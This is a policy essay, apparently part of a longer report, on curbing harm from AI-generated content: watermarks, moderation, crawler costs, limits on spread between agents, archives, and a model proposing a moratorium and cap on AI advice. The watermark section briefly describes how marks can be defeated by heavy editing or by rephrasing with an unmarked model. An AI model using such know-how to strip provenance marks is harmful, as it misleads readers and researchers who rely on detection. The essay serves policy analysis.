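Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company has signed the code and that models launched in the EU since 2 August carry marks from the start. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marks apply wherever Anthropic offers these models, so one market's rule has changed a product worldwide.

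Anthropic's text watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect. It has several weaknesses:

- It works poorly on short passages and is weaker in factual ones, where the model has fewer words to choose from, as Android Authority reports.
- Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model.
- Heavy editing, or rephrasing by a model without a watermark, can remove it, though the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that this may make the text worse.

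Separate keys also create a problem for anyone filtering the whole web. If ten companies each supply a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text, and their mistakes are independent, the ten together wrongly flag almost 10% of it.

Some of the harm falls on human writers. Axios warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied it up or translated it. A site that rejected all marked text would then lose human knowledge, perhaps most of all from people writing in a second language.

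Critics also feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), an expert who helped lead the drafting of the code replied that quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words. Uuk also cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Lower engagement could reduce the reward for flooding the web with AI text, but it also gives publishers a reason to remove the watermarks.

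Websites can also set their own admission rules. These have cut inflow in simulations, but a strict rule may turn away newcomers who contribute poorly at first but would have improved with practice.

### Moderation and limits on spread

Moderators can remove bad material whoever wrote it, so their work is useful even where marks fail. Spam control is good evidence that this can work at scale. But AI text often looks competent even when its facts or sources are wrong, so checking it takes time. Noroozian and colleagues expect the burden to be heaviest for small communities, such as editors of minority-language encyclopedias.

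Serving AI companies also uses money that could go to moderation. By April 2025, crawlers accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic to the Wikimedia Foundation's projects, which include Wikipedia. Bandwidth for downloading the projects' images, audio and video had risen by 50% since January 2024. Fees from heavy users could support moderation, but Noroozian and colleagues point out that a commons often has no single owner to receive the money.

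The best evidence for limiting spread comes from work on AI agents, in particular the message filter that Xie and colleagues tested. But separating agents so that they can't communicate also stops them from correcting one another.

A delay can limit spread without cutting agents off. Suppose each faulty package in a software registry leads to 1.5 more on average. If the registry holds new packages for two days and its checks catch half of the faulty ones in that time, each leads to an average of 0.75 more and the fault dies out. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so the registry would need a faster route for them.

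Shared code is easy to restore to an earlier state, but a rollback can't recall a leaked file or reverse a payment. Requiring approval in advance is safer for actions that can't be undone this way, although people who have to approve too many requests may stop reading them.

### Archives and human practice

An archive of text from before 2022 contains almost no AI writing. It makes repair possible, as real data did for the deteriorated models in Zhang's experiment, but it can't prevent damage.

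Archives are a good example of option value, because nobody can make a new copy of the 2021 web once the existing ones are gone. If an archive costs 1 to keep and would reduce a loss of 100 to 60, it is worth keeping when the chance of that loss is above 2.5%. An archive becomes less valuable over time because it contains nothing about later events, and it may preserve poisoned pages along with good ones.

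Archives also need new material with a reliable record of when and where it appeared. Noroozian and colleagues want technical standards that distinguish archive crawlers from AI and search crawlers, so that a site can block one kind without blocking the others. This would prevent much of the accidental harm that blocking now does.

Practice can preserve the skills people would need if they had to work without an AI system. A hospital could have its doctors diagnose some cases before they see the AI's answer. This would take extra time, so the hospital would have to choose cases where a delay doesn't endanger the patient. The practice would also show how well the doctors could cope without the system.

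### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues take a more drastic approach to the threshold in their model of knowledge collapse. A regulator would deliberately make AI advice less accurate so that people keep a reason to learn. If the advice has precision τ and the regulator adds random error with precision κ, the precision that reaches the user is

1 / (1/τ + 1/κ)

Adding error with a precision of 3 to advice with a precision of 6 gives users advice with a precision of 2. Under the policy, the regulator first imposes a temporary moratorium on all AI advice, so that people learn more and rebuild general knowledge. Once the stock of knowledge is safely above the threshold, the regulator allows AI advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best for welfare.

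A moratorium must last much longer if it starts late. In the simplified version of the model with an elasticity of effort of 6, if the later cap still reduces the reward for learning by 20%, knowledge collapses from any stock below about 0.4. A moratorium that begins at 0.3 needs four periods to lift the stock past that level, and one that begins at 0.2 needs about 15. If the stock has already fallen below about 0.07, a moratorium would come too late to prevent collapse.

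Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future. A temporary loss doesn't change this average, so a moratorium counts as harmless whether it lasts four periods or 400. If a period is a year, a moratorium might leave people without useful medical or legal advice for 15 years without lowering the average. A criterion that gave these years some weight could favour a shorter moratorium or none.

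The plain-language summary, MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes a two-phase policy as necessary "in general", but the result applies only when effort is elastic enough to create a trap. A community that still has plenty of knowledge can skip the moratorium, and the cap changes nothing if AI is less accurate than the best level. The case for a cap doesn't depend on a trap, because welfare in the model eventually falls as AI becomes more accurate even when the elasticity is below 4.

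The cap would be difficult to set. When knowledge is pooled very widely, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which collapse becomes unavoidable, where α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. An elasticity of 6 means an α of about 1.17, so the best cap is about 86% of the collapse level, and a regulator who set it 17% too high would reach the point of collapse. This margin shrinks as people respond more strongly to a falling reward, and nobody has measured that response.

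Kallel and El Louadi object that the policy is politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in limiting what its models can do. Accuracy also has many dimensions, which makes a cap hard to define and harder to verify across borders. They think rules for particular professions and warnings like those on medicines are more feasible.

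If experts keep teaching for their own reasons, as Robbins expects, there may be no trap and no need for a moratorium. A cap could also be a mistake in any field where AI adds more to general knowledge than it takes away by discouraging people's effort.

### What is worth doing even if nothing can tip

Some measures would be useful even if damage rose smoothly and stopped when its cause did. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better pooling of human knowledge raises long-run welfare in their model whenever a high-knowledge state exists, with or without a trap. Public forums, open repositories and good search tools all help pool knowledge. When there is a trap, better pooling also lowers the stock at which knowledge collapses. But once pooling is extensive, each further tenfold increase raises the AI accuracy a community can tolerate by only about the same amount. Better pooling is therefore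 worthwhile but can't keep up indefinitely with rapidly improving AI.

Professional training standards also help in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that requirements such as a minimum number of years of medical training keep effort from falling too far when the reward for learning drops. Many professions already have such rules, so governments could simply keep them. However, the rules make entering a profession slower and more expensive.

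Archives and version histories are worth keeping because files are lost and people make mistakes even without AI. Limits on what an agent can access prevent ordinary accidents, and support for moderators improves a site even if its backlog would never grow out of control. The case for marking AI text is more modest. Marking helps readers and researchers recognize AI text, but it needs better protection for human writers whose work passes through an AI tool.

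A moratorium on AI advice or a ban on communication between agents is much harder to justify without a threshold. Governments that want to keep such measures available can prepare the legal powers and decide in advance what evidence would trigger them and when they would expire. Preparing these measures costs far less than imposing them, and an expiry date makes a mistaken restriction easier to undo.

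They could also require developers to renew their commitments whenever important evidence arrives. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, people's pledges before the first round did not predict what their groups eventually gave, but their pledges halfway through generally did.
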